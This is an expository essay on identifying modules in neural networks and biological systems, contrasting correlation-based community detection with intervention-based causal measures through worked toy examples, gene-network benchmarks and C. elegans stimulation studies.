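# Finding modules in neural networks by intervention and by correlated activity

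## Modules, correlation and intervention in a four-unit network

A module is a group of units in a network that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. Biologists have long described organs and gene circuits as modules that do separate jobs with some independence, and neuroscientists look for modules in the brain. More recently, researchers have begun to look for them in artificial neural networks. If such a network could be divided into modules, researchers could study one at a time, with some idea of how changing it would affect the others.

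An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations performed by units. Each unit takes numbers from the input or from earlier units and outputs one number, its activation. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units. After training, the same input always produces the same activations in the networks considered here. Looking for modules means looking for a partition, which assigns every unit to exactly one group. There is no agreed criterion for a good partition, and Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call defining and measuring modularity an open problem.

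The usual method of finding modules, borrowed from neuroscience and systems biology, uses correlated activity. An analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and computes the correlation between every pair of units. These correlations form the edges of a graph called a correlation network, or a functional network in neuroscience. A clustering algorithm then divides the graph into groups. Another method is to intervene by changing something inside the network or in its input and tracing what else changes. The two methods can put module boundaries in different places, as a four-unit network can show.

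### Ducks and shadows

The example comes from *Selection Theorems*, a sequence of posts on modularity by Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research (CallumMcDougall, 2022). It describes a hypothetical network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. If training produces two entirely separate tracks of computation, one per count, the tracks will still show a lot of statistical dependence. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts rise and fall together in the training pictures, even though no signal passes between the tracks.

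To put numbers on this, let d stand for the duck content of a picture and s for its shadow content. Each is +1 (many) or −1 (few), and both values are equally common. The duck track has two units and so does the shadow track:

a1 = d, a2 = a1

b1 = s, b2 = b1

If d and s agree in nine pictures out of ten, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Units on the same track are exact copies of each other, so they correlate at 1, while every duck unit then correlates at 0.8 with every shadow unit.

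The 0.8 correlation comes from a common input, which makes two units correlate although neither affects the other. Using a more sophisticated measure of dependence does not remove this effect. Mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another, is 0.53 between a1 and b1, out of a possible 1. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives the extreme case, in which two nodes copy the same coin toss. Their mutual information is one bit, but the information flow between them is zero.

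### Newman's Q on the correlation graph

To turn a graph into modules an analyst needs a score for partitions. The most common is the modularity Q of the physicist M. E. J. Newman: the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the edges were placed at random and each node kept its total weight. For graphs with weighted edges, Newman (2004), in *Analysis of weighted networks*, writes it as

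Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, and kᵢ is the strength of node i, the sum of the weights of its edges. The sum of all strengths is 2m. The factor δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 when i and j belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within the same group contribute to Q. Q cannot exceed 1, and according to Newman, a value of about 0.3 or more usually indicates a good division.

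In the duck-and-shadow network, each unit has one edge of weight 1 and two of weight 0.8, so its strength is 2.6 and 2m is 10.4. The true partition puts the duck units in one group and the shadow units in the other. The weight inside these groups, counted in both directions as the formula requires, is 4, which is 4/10.4 = 0.385 of the total. Each group has half of the total strength, so random placement would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the weight inside groups. Q is therefore 0.385 − 0.5 = −0.115.

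Putting all four units into one module gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0, a higher score than keeping the tracks separate gives. None of the fifteen possible partitions of four units scores above zero, so an analyst who maximises Q will merge the tracks.

If d and s have correlation r, the true partition scores 1/(1 + 2r) − 1/2, which is positive only when r is below 0.5. The same threshold follows from *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006), which collects the terms Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m into a matrix and shows that no division can have positive Q unless that matrix has a positive eigenvalue. For the four units, the eigenvalues are 0, −1, −1 and 1 − 2r. At r = 0.8 none is positive, so the graph is indivisible in Newman's terms.

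The example gets the direction of the error right, but the threshold of 0.5 depends partly on the size of the network. With n exact copies in each track, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, so tracks of ten units each would stay separate up to a correlation of 0.9. The merger also depends on how the diagonal of the matrix is treated. Newman's example matrices have zeros there, whereas a correlation matrix has ones, since everything correlates perfectly with itself. If the analyst leaves the ones in, the true partition scores 0.056, higher than any other. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review, covers a version of Q with a resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the expected share. The tracks separate when γ is between about 1.23 and 1.54; below that range they merge, and above it every unit becomes its own module. An analyst who didn't already know the answer would have little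 reason to choose a value in that range.

### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention sets or changes an input or an activation from outside and measures what follows. The word covers three different practices.

An experimenter can perturb the input by changing d while holding s fixed, which changes a1 and a2 but not b1 and b2. This requires a picture of a duck without a shadow, which the training data rarely contain. Ordinary photographs of ducks include the shadows, so both tracks respond to the common input again. Input perturbations also reveal only similarity in what units respond to, which Lange and colleagues distinguish from similarity in what the units affect.

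Another intervention is to nudge an activation by a small amount ε. Nudging a1 while the picture stays the same raises a2 by ε and leaves both shadow units unchanged. For small enough nudges, the derivative of one activation with respect to another describes the effect. Here the derivative with respect to a1 is 1 for a2 and 0 for either shadow unit. Perturbation modularity, a score for systems that evolve in time, uses these nudges and is high when their effects stay in the group where they began.

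Ablation is a more drastic intervention, in which the experimenter sets a unit's activation to zero or replaces it with its average over the data or its value on another picture. In the duck track, the average happens to be zero. Whichever replacement the experimenter chooses for a1, a2 takes the same value and the shadow units don't change.

All three practices agree on this network. Draw a graph of the effects of nudges, with an edge of weight 1 wherever nudging one unit moves another by the same amount, and it has two edges, a1–a2 and b1–b2. Effects have a direction and Q ignores it, but there is precedent for that. Newman applied the weighted method to a record of which of sixteen rhesus monkeys groomed which, and simply added up the grooming in both directions. On the graph of effects all the weight lies inside the tracks and random placement would still put half of it there, so the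 true partition scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The scores of all fifteen partitions are:

| Partition | Number of this kind | Q on correlations (0.8) | Q on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four units together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two tracks | 1 | −0.115 | 0.5 |
| Three units and one alone | 4 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| One track together, the other split up | 2 | −0.183 | 0.125 |
| Two pairs, each mixing the tracks | 2 | −0.192 | −0.5 |
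| One mixed pair, the others alone | 4 | −0.221 | −0.375 |
| Every unit alone | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Different kinds of intervention stop agreeing once the network is slightly more complex. Suppose the duck track has a third unit t, which outputs +1 when a1 is above zero and −1 otherwise. A small nudge to a1 never moves it across zero, so t does not change, and a graph built from derivatives leaves t outside the duck module. Replacing a1 with its value from a picture of the opposite kind flips t every time, which puts t inside the module. Setting a1 to zero makes t output −1 for every picture, but this is a response to a value that a1 never takes on real data. Larger networks are harder still to test by intervention, because later parts of a language model sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

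### A link that correlation misses

Common input produces correlation between units that aren't connected. Correlation can also miss a real connection, for example when a unit multiplies its inputs. Let u and v be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = u × v. The correlation of c with u is the average of u × c, which is the average of v, which is zero. By the same argument, c does not correlate with v. The correlation graph of these three units therefore has no edges, even though flipping either u or v alone always flips c.

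Intervention can also miss this link if the experimenter averages the signed effects. Raising u from −1 to +1 increases c by 2 when v is +1 and decreases it by 2 when v is −1, so the average effect over the data is zero. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses the binary form of the same function, exclusive-or, to rule out the average causal effect as a measure of causal strength for the same reason. The experimenter can avoid the problem by taking the absolute value of each effect before averaging. This gives 2 for both links, and Q on the resulting graph is highest when u, v and c form one module.

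Combining the two errors gives a worse result than either alone. Suppose both tracks of the duck-and-shadow network pass through a sign switch g, an extra input that is randomly +1 or −1, independent of the other inputs, so that a2 = a1 × g and b2 = b1 × g. Then a1 does not correlate with a2, nor b1 with b2. But a1 correlates with b1 at 0.8, and so does a2 with b2, because g multiplies both and cancels out. The correlation graph has only those two edges. Maximising Q therefore puts a1 and b1 in one module and a2 and b2 in another. This division scores 0.5, well above the threshold in Newman's rule of thumb for a good division, while dividing the network into its actual tracks scores −0.5.

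Unlike the merger at 0.8, this error persists when units are added. With many copies of each of the four units, the wrong partition still scores 0.5, and the partition into tracks always scores below 0.06. If the graph is built from the average size of nudge effects, the tracks again score 0.5. If it is built from the average signed effect, it is empty.

### Mutual information and the do-operator

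Mutual information can detect non-linear dependence that correlation misses, so it is a natural candidate for defining the edges of a better graph. Pairwise mutual information still misses the product, because u alone gives no information about c. Common input also remains a problem. The standard response is to condition on the shared cause, which means measuring how much information two units give about each other once the cause is known. In a neural network, the input is the shared cause of all the units' activity, so one would condition on the input.

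This fails completely in a deterministic network, because the input determines every activation, and a quantity with only one possible value shares no information with anything. Given the picture, the mutual information is zero both between a1 and a2, which are connected, and between a1 and b1, which are not. CallumMcDougall, Bushnaq and Avery use a chain of arithmetic to show what is lost. A holds the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's answer to the original number. C uses B's answer, although anyone who knows A could work out that answer without B.

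Conditioning on less than the whole input does not produce a usable scale either, at least for activations that vary continuously. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) study the case in which one variable is a deterministic function of two others. They prove that under mild conditions, for a wide class of such functions, the conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite. It therefore shows whether information flows but not how much, and a weighted graph needs the amount. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the values into discrete bins, and the Alignment Forum posts suggest a similar approach with about ten bins per neuron, but the result then depends on the size of the bins.

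McDougall and the two co-authors turn instead to the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for intervention. P(c | do(B = b)) is the probability that C takes the value c when somebody forces B to the value b, whatever B's ordinary causes would have made of it. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, call this imposing a value, as opposed to observing it. The posts propose the following measure of the information that B sends to C:

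I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ ( P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) )

The sum runs over all values b and c. For the original duck-and-shadow network, the measure correctly gives 1 bit from a1 to a2 and 0 bits from a1 to b1.

The paper gives no proof of its formula and tests it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. It leaves open how to apply the formula when two modules span several layers and exchange information in both directions. The main concern is which values to impose on B, and how often. The paper provisionally uses the values B takes in ordinary running, with the same frequencies, but shuffled so that they no longer depend on the input.

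The choice matters because the data do not show how a network behaves on combinations of values that never occur, and interventions create such combinations. Ay and Polani, whose information flow measure had already combined mutual information with the do-operator in 2006, give an example. Nodes X and Y both copy a coin toss, so they always agree. In one version, a third node Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree and tosses a separate coin when they differ. Observation cannot distinguish the two versions, but when an intervention holds Y fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first and about 0.31 bits in the second.

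The formula is also suspect in two other ways. First, it compares the effect of an intervention with P(c), the frequency of c in ordinary running, whereas Ay and Polani compare it with the frequency of c under the interventions themselves. The results can differ enormously. If X and Y copy the same coin flip and Z is their exclusive-or, then Z is always 0 in the data, but forcing X makes it 1 half of the time. The formula in the posts then divides by zero and returns infinity, while Ay and Polani's gives zero. Neither number is much use as an edge weight. Second, when c is the product of u and v, forcing u to +1 leaves c equally likely to be +1 or −1, because v varies freely. The formula therefore gives zero bits for the link from u to c, even though flipping u always flips c when v is held fixed.

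Ay and Polani address this by imposing the other cause too. With v held fixed, the flow from u to c is 1 bit. But Janzing and colleagues point out that this method fails when the variable held fixed drives the one under study. In the duck track, holding d fixed leaves a1 with only one possible value, so the flow from a1 to a2 drops to zero, just as it did under ordinary conditioning. They propose intervening on connections instead of units. They cut the arrow from X to Y, give Y values of X drawn at random from X's usual distribution, and measure how far the behaviour of the whole system departs from normal. In practice this means shuffling the recorded values of X across the data, the same choice of values that McDougall and colleagues made. Janzing and colleagues justify this choice on the ground that X's usual distribution is the only one observable at the cut. The measure gives 1 bit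 for a1 to a2 and 1 bit for u to c, so it avoids both errors.

It still scores arrows, and a module is larger than a single arrow. Janzing and colleagues warn that a set of arrows can have non-zero strength even when each arrow in it has zero strength, so adding up the strengths of single arrows can miss their joint effect.

There are also general objections to intervention. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) lists several: it disturbs the system, it is costly, and it is sometimes impossible, as with the stock prices of 2008. Most of these are weak objections for a trained network, because anyone with access to the weights can copy, alter and rerun it. The remaining objection, that somebody must decide what type of intervention to make, still fully applies.

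### Tests of a faithful boundary

The true modules of the four-unit network are known from its construction, but those of a real network are not, so a proposed boundary there needs other evidence. We can call the boundary faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions, stays much the same under reasonable changes of method, and scores higher than a suitable null model would.

Prediction comes first because it is what people want modules for. If a1 and a2 form a module, then disturbing a1 should change a2 and have little effect on the other units. The merged module that correlation produces leads to either no such prediction about b1 and b2 or a false one. This test risks being circular, because a partition based on the effects of nudges will naturally fit those effects. The partition is better supported if it also predicts the effects of deletions, or of nudges on inputs that were not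 used to draw it.

In the four-unit network, the true partition is much more stable on the graph of effects than on the correlation graph. On the correlation graph it is best only when γ is between about 1.23 and 1.54, and the treatment of the diagonal can change whether it is best. On the graph of effects it is best for every γ between 0 and 4, and putting ones on the diagonal leaves its score at 0.5. Some disagreement between methods is informative, however. If the threshold unit t falls outside the duck module under nudges but inside it under replacements, both results are correct, and a report should name the kind of intervention along with the modules.

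The null model is the baseline of what one would see without modules, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, stress how heavily the result depends on it. Newman's baseline shuffles edges as if each could vary independently, but correlations constrain one another. For example, if a1 correlates perfectly with a2 and at 0.8 with b1, then a2 must also correlate at 0.8 with b1. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (2021) gives this constraint as the reason the standard baseline is inconsistent for correlation matrices, and *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) warns of biased results from algorithms designed for ordinary networks.

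MacMahon and Garlaschelli's alternative subtracts the correlations that noise would produce and, optionally, those due to a trend that all units share. For the ducks and shadows, removing the shared trend leaves the right pattern, with +0.1 between units on the same track and −0.1 between units on different tracks. But what remains is weaker than the level the method treats as noise, so the full procedure would discard it too.

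Graphs of effects also need a baseline. Each unit in the four-unit network has exactly one partner, and randomly rewiring the two edges while keeping one partner per unit always gives two pairs, with a best Q of 0.5. The original network scores no higher than this, so a score of 0.5 on four units is not evidence of modules, even though the modules in this network are real.

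## Correlation networks in brain imaging and gene expression

Neuroscientists and geneticists have built networks from correlations for about two decades, largely because recordings of activity are easier to get than maps of physical connections. Both fields have standard procedures. They have also encountered the errors of the four-unit example in real data, and some of those errors have decent remedies.

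### Brain scans

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity in each part of the brain. The analyst divides the brain into regions, extracts one time series per region, and filters it to keep slow fluctuations, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second. The analyst then correlates every pair of series and builds the network from the resulting matrix. In one study covered in *Introduction to correlation networks*, Wang and colleagues compared children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder to healthy children. They scanned each child at rest for eight minutes, taking an image every two seconds, and divided the brain into 90 regions, which gave about 240 readings per region and 4,005 pairs of regions.

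Some correlations are negative, but most tools for analysing networks accept only positive weights. Analysts usually set the negative values to zero or take absolute values. Setting them to zero hides the fact that two regions move in opposition, while taking absolute values treats a correlation of −0.8 as if it were +0.8. Less commonly, analysts compute Q separately for the positive and negative edges and combine the results so that negative edges between groups raise a partition's score.

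The analyst then chooses a threshold, keeps the correlations above it, and often replaces them all with 1. There is no agreed rule for choosing the threshold, and results are often sensitive to it; Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5. Using the same threshold for everyone produces denser networks for people whose correlations are higher overall, and density alone changes many network measures. Keeping the same proportion of edges for each person avoids this, but includes weak and doubtful edges for people with low correlations.

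Finally, an algorithm searches for the partition with the highest Q. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every region in its own group and moves regions one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q most. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

A threshold is an unreliable way to remove indirect links. Suppose two regions do not interact, but both interact with a third. If the direct correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 and the indirect one is 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes only the indirect link. If the direct correlations in another part of the same brain are 0.3 and 0.4 and the indirect one is 0.2, the same threshold removes the direct links too.

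### Gene expression

Geneticists measure how active each gene is in samples from many individuals and correlate the genes across samples. The WGCNA software, which geneticists often use for this, raises the absolute value of each correlation to a power β, so the weight of an edge is aᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|^β. This shrinks weak edges towards zero without a hard threshold. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.26 and a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.0007.

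The standard procedure then replaces each weight with the topological overlap, which also counts the neighbours that two genes share:

TOMᵢⱼ = (Σᵤ aᵢᵤaᵤⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all other genes u, and kᵢ is the total weight of gene i's edges to other genes. Hierarchical clustering uses 1 − TOM as a distance and joins the two closest genes, then the next closest genes or groups, until all the genes are in one tree. Cutting the tree's branches gives the modules.

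On the duck-and-shadow network, the power makes a large difference. With β = 1, the overlap is 0.88 within a track and 0.86 between tracks, which is too close to separate the tracks reliably. With β = 6, the values are 0.75 and 0.35, and the tree has two clear branches. But the higher power works only because the correlations within a track are larger than those due to the common input. In the version with the sign switch, a1 correlates with b1 and not with a2, and the tree joins a1 to b1 at any power. Genes also have many common inputs, including age, temperature and the laboratory that processed the sample.

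### Transitivity

If A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C must correlate as well. The lower bound is

r(A,C) ≥ r(A,B) r(B,C) − √((1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²))

If both correlations are 0.8, the correlation between A and C is at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. This is because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two series, treated as vectors after their means are subtracted. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.28.

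The bound is positive only if the two squared correlations add up to more than 1, so two correlations of 0.7 do not guarantee that the third is positive. In practice the third correlation tends to be well above the minimum. For instance, when A and C are linearly related only through B, their correlation is the product of the other two, or 0.64 in the example.

*On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that this property gives correlation networks a non-random structure even when the system has none. Correlation networks are more clustered than random networks, meaning that two neighbours of a node are more often connected to each other. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, the 2012 study found this clustering even in networks built from independent processes.

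In a short recording with ten independent readings per unit, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard deviation of about a third, so values of 0.5 are common. If unit A happens to correlate at 0.5 with both B and C, the expected correlation between B and C is 0.25 rather than zero. Chance correlations therefore tend to form triangles. Community detection looks for groups of nodes with many links among themselves, so it can find convincing groups in noise.

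Comparing the network with one built from shuffled recordings helps, because the shuffled network has the same bias. *Multiplane Calcium Imaging Reveals Disrupted Development of Network Topology*, a study of zebrafish larvae, divided the clustering of each network by the average for 100 networks made from randomised time series and matched for density. The normalised clustering still rose between the third and fourth days after fertilisation, so transitivity alone does not account for the rise. Randomly rewiring the edges of the finished network would be a poor substitute, because rewired networks have so little clustering that almost any correlation network looks unusually clustered in comparison.

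### Null models

Newman's Q relies on just such a rewired baseline. MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out what it amounts to when the edges are correlations. The strength of a unit is then its covariance with the sum of all the series, and the baseline kᵢkⱼ/2m turns out to be

corr(Xᵢ, X_total) × corr(Xⱼ, X_total)

Q is therefore higher when two units in the same module correlate more than their separate correlations with the whole system would suggest. If the units were independent, the expected correlation would be zero.

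This baseline depends on the size of the groups, because a large group makes up much of the total. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider 1,000 series in eight communities of between 4 and 502 members, with perfect correlation inside each community and none between them. The baseline is 0.75 for pairs in the largest community and almost zero for pairs in the smallest. They conclude that the largest community is, paradoxically, hard to detect. In this ideal case, though, Q would still keep it whole, since every pair inside it exceeds the baseline. The small communities are more easily merged. If a shared trend adds a correlation of just 0.01 between communities, this far exceeds the baseline of about 0.0007 for pairs that span the two smallest, so merging those two raises Q.

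MacMahon and Garlaschelli's alternative uses random matrix theory to identify noise and any shared trend, then subtracts both. Each eigenvalue of a correlation matrix measures how much of the variation follows one pattern of joint activity. If N independent series have length T, and N and T are both large, the eigenvalues stay below about (1 + √(N/T))². The method treats everything under that limit as noise and the pattern with the largest eigenvalue as the shared trend. In tests on 1,000 artificial series with eight planted communities, it recovered the communities perfectly or almost perfectly, even when the noise and the shared trend were both stronger than the community signal.

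MacMahon and Garlaschelli also applied the method to 445 American stocks over 2,500 trading days. Noise alone would produce eigenvalues up to about 2, but the largest was about 175, since most stocks rise and fall with the market. The ordinary Q put all 445 stocks into one community, much as it merged the ducks and shadows. The corrected version found five, and some industries, such as energy, were largely or wholly within one community. The negative correlations that remained between the five communities are not extra evidence for them, because MacMahon and Garlaschelli prove that any partition that maximises their score has non-positive total correlations between its communities.

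The correction needs more time points than units, which is feasible for 90 brain regions but not for thousands of genes measured in a few hundred samples. It may also be too strict. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* applied the version that removes both noise and the shared trend to five empirical data sets and found no significant communities in any of them. A simpler baseline that treats all units alike was too lenient, reporting significant communities in matrices built to contain no structure beyond the strength of each node. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, object more broadly to converting a dynamical system into a graph of dependences.

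### Feedback and partial correlation

A better null model still does not separate direct from indirect links, and strong feedback makes them especially hard to distinguish. For example, suppose four units form a ring, and each unit's activity is w times the sum of its two neighbours' activity, plus independent noise. Opposite units are not connected. When w is small, correlation separates the connected pairs from the unconnected ones quite well. As w approaches 0.5, where the feedback would become unstable, activity spreads round the whole ring and all the correlations approach 1.

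The usual remedy is partial correlation, which measures how two units correlate once a linear regression has removed the influence of all the others. For the ring, the values are:

| | Weak feedback (w = 0.1) | Strong feedback (w = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, connected pair | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Correlation, unconnected pair | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Partial correlation, connected pair | 0.20 | 0.64 |
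| Partial correlation, unconnected pair | −0.02 | −0.29 |

Under strong feedback, partial correlation recovers a difference that ordinary correlation barely shows. It also creates a spurious negative link between opposite units. These units drive the same two neighbours, so when the neighbours' activity is held fixed, a high value in one unit implies a low value in the other. An analyst who takes absolute values would mistake this link for a real connection of moderate strength.

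Partial correlation fails for the ducks and shadows because exact copies make the correlation matrix impossible to invert. A little measurement noise solves this. Suppose the noise lowers the correlation within a track from 1 to 0.95 and the correlation between tracks from 0.8 to 0.76. The partial correlations are then 0.88 within a track and 0.05 between tracks, so the method removes nearly all of the common input's effect without any intervention. This depends on recorded units that reflect the common input well.

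Some studies have found that partial correlations also match the anatomical wiring of the brain better than ordinary correlations do, but they have greater sampling error. With L independent readings of N units, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 1/√(L − N − 1), after a standard transformation, compared with 1/√(L − 3) for an ordinary correlation. For 240 readings of 90 regions, the standard error is 0.08 for partial correlations and 0.06 for ordinary ones. For 200 regions, the partial correlation figure would be 0.16, and with more units than readings, partial correlations cannot be calculated this way. The graphical lasso, a method that penalises non-zero partial correlations, can still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that most pairs have no direct link.

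### Reproducibility and use

The best-known networks from resting brain scans recur across people and laboratories, which is good evidence that they are not sampling noise. It is weaker evidence about where the boundaries of causal modules lie, because correlations caused by a common input also recur. For example, any new collection of ordinary duck photographs would merge the two tracks again.

Co-expression modules have also been useful without proof that they are causal units. In a study summarised in the review of correlation networks, Chen and colleagues used WGCNA to compare people with and without schizophrenia. The division of genes into modules did not differ significantly between the groups, but the main pattern of joint activity in two of the modules, called the module's "eigengene", was significantly associated with the disease. The most central gene in each of these modules,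 NOTCH2 in one and MT1X in the other, was a specific candidate to follow up. The researchers found similar results for bipolar disorder. A module can serve as a marker of disease even if a common input produced it, but someone who wants to treat the disease by changing one of the module's genes also needs to know whether that gene affects the disease.

### Knocking down genes

Gene editing allows biologists to reduce the activity of one chosen gene in a cell and then measure the others. In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used such data to test whether interventions help algorithms infer gene networks. The data came from two human cell lines, with about 163,000 cells each. Experimenters had knocked down 622 different genes in one line and 383 in the other. About 11,000 cells in each line had no gene knocked down. Some algorithms received only these cells, while others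 also received the cells with knockdowns.

The true network is unknown, so Chevalley and colleagues held back a fifth of the cells for testing. If an algorithm predicted that gene A affects gene B, they measured how far B's distribution shifted in held-back cells where A had been knocked down. They also sampled pairs for which the algorithm predicted no effect and counted how often knocking down the first gene did affect the second. Finally, they compared the predictions with databases of known biological interactions.

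The algorithms that used interventions did not outperform the others. GIES, which extends the observational algorithm GES to use interventions, did no better than GES on either cell line. GRNBoost and Sortnregress, neither of which uses interventions, each ranked first on one cell line. GRNBoost just predicts each gene's activity from that of the other genes.

Scale was a large part of the problem. Most of the causal algorithms could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into subsets and joined the resulting networks. Some of these algorithms assume that no common cause is missing from their input, but a common cause may be in a different subset from the genes it affects. Many also assume no feedback loops, which are common in gene regulation. Adding more knockdowns to the training data did not reliably improve the results.

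These failures are better evidence about the algorithms than about the value of intervention. Chevalley and colleagues later ran a public contest on the same benchmark, and *The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley, 2025) reports that the winning entries significantly improved on the earlier methods. Mean Difference, one of the top performers on the benchmark, does hardly any inference. It uses the average change in B when A is knocked down as the strength of the link. Its success is partly circular, because the benchmark scores predictions by the effects of the same knockdowns in other cells. Still, it suggests that the measured effects contained information that the more elaborate causal models failed to use.

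Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, looked for the source of the gap by simulating gene networks with known links. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on the accuracy and completeness of its links, with more weight on accuracy. On networks of ten genes without measurement noise, the two best interventional methods scored 0.92 and 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, and GIES 0.76. GRNBoost2, a successor of GRNBoost that does not explicitly use interventions, came last with 0.53. Part of its deficit came from links it pointed the wrong way, which would matter less for finding modules with a score that ignores direction.

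The advantage did not carry over to real cells. Sprengel and Velten used melanoma cells in which experimenters had targeted 248 genes, with 3 to 435 cells per usable target. The methods performed unreliably on these data, which they attribute to biological and technical noise and to the algorithms' trouble with scale. In the simulations, accurate recovery had required strong interventions, many samples and little noise. Experiments on a trained neural network can meet all three conditions, but scale remains an obstacle. DCDI, one of the two best methods on ten genes, did not finish within 48 hours on simulated networks of more than 50 genes, and even a small neural network usually has more than 50 units.

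## The nervous system of C. elegans mapped by stimulation

Biologists know at least the wiring of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whereas nobody knew the true network in the gene experiments. The worm has 302 neurons, each with its own name, and researchers have traced the contacts between them in electron microscope images. This map, called a connectome, covers chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter onto another, and gap junctions, which join two neurons electrically. Researchers can also record nearly every neuron in the worm's head at once and stimulate them one at a time, so they can compare wiring, spontaneous activity and responses to stimulation neuron by neuron.

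### One neuron every thirty seconds

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when their calcium rises, as it does during activity. Coloured markers show which neuron is which. A laser focused to the size of one cell body stimulated a neuron for half a second or less, while a microscope recorded the whole head twice a second. Every 30 seconds, software moved the laser to another neuron, usually chosen at random, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

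The combined recordings from 113 worms cover 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In each pair, one neuron receives the stimulus and the other may respond. The team measured some pairs 59 times and others only once.

To decide whether a pair was connected, the researchers compared the second neuron's activity after they stimulated the first with its activity in recordings without stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the accepted connections would be false. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed. A separate test identified pairs with a reliably negligible response. Many pairs passed neither test, so a gap in the atlas often means there were too few measurements to decide. But an analyst who looks for modules in the accepted connections has to treat every gap as an absent link.

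The targeting was fairly precise. A neuron did not respond when the laser was aimed 4 micrometres away from it. Close neighbours of the target responded to about a quarter of the stimulations, and Randi and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how often the laser stimulated neighbours by accident. They suspect that most of these responses were to the target neuron's activity rather than to the laser.

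### Predicting responses from the wiring

The responses broadly followed the wiring. A neuron was more likely to respond if it had a direct contact with the stimulated neuron, and the chance fell with each extra step between them. Pairs that showed a response were on average 2.1 steps apart by the shortest route. But many pairs with a direct contact reliably showed no response.

For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole wiring diagram, so that activity could spread along every route. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and guessed from gene expression whether it would excite or inhibit. The simulation predicted the measured responses worse than guessing the average response for every pair would have (R² was below zero). The fit improved when they adjusted the strengths and signs to match the measurements, without adding connections, but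 it was still poor.

One reason is that neurons also signal outside synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid and can act on any neuron with a matching receptor. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

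Across the whole head, 53 pairs were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out pairs that also had a working synaptic route. In 85% of the 53 pairs, the receiving neuron still responded to at least one other neuron in the mutants, so the mutation had not simply silenced it. A boundary drawn from the wiring alone can therefore separate neurons that affect each other.

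Later work suggested that the connectome explains more of the responses than earlier work had found. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, 2024) fitted a linear model to the stimulation data, allowing connections only where the connectome has synapses. In worms held out of the fitting, the model captured the responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. It did so even for pairs of neurons with no direct connection, by passing activity through other neurons. Shuffling the wiring made the model much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve it.

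Together, the two results suggest that the wiring is a good guide to the routes signals can take, but that synapse counts predict the strength of those signals poorly. Signals that travel outside synapses probably account for a small share of the total. In *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Creamer told The Transmitter that these signals may still be very important for individual connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of their effect.

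### Predicting correlations from responses

Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity in separate worms without the light-activated protein and computed the correlations between neurons. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the simulation of the wiring did only somewhat better. The atlas predicted them best. For this prediction, the team simulated activity in one neuron, used the measured responses to calculate the activity of every other neuron, and computed the resulting correlations. They then averaged the results over many choices of the first neuron.

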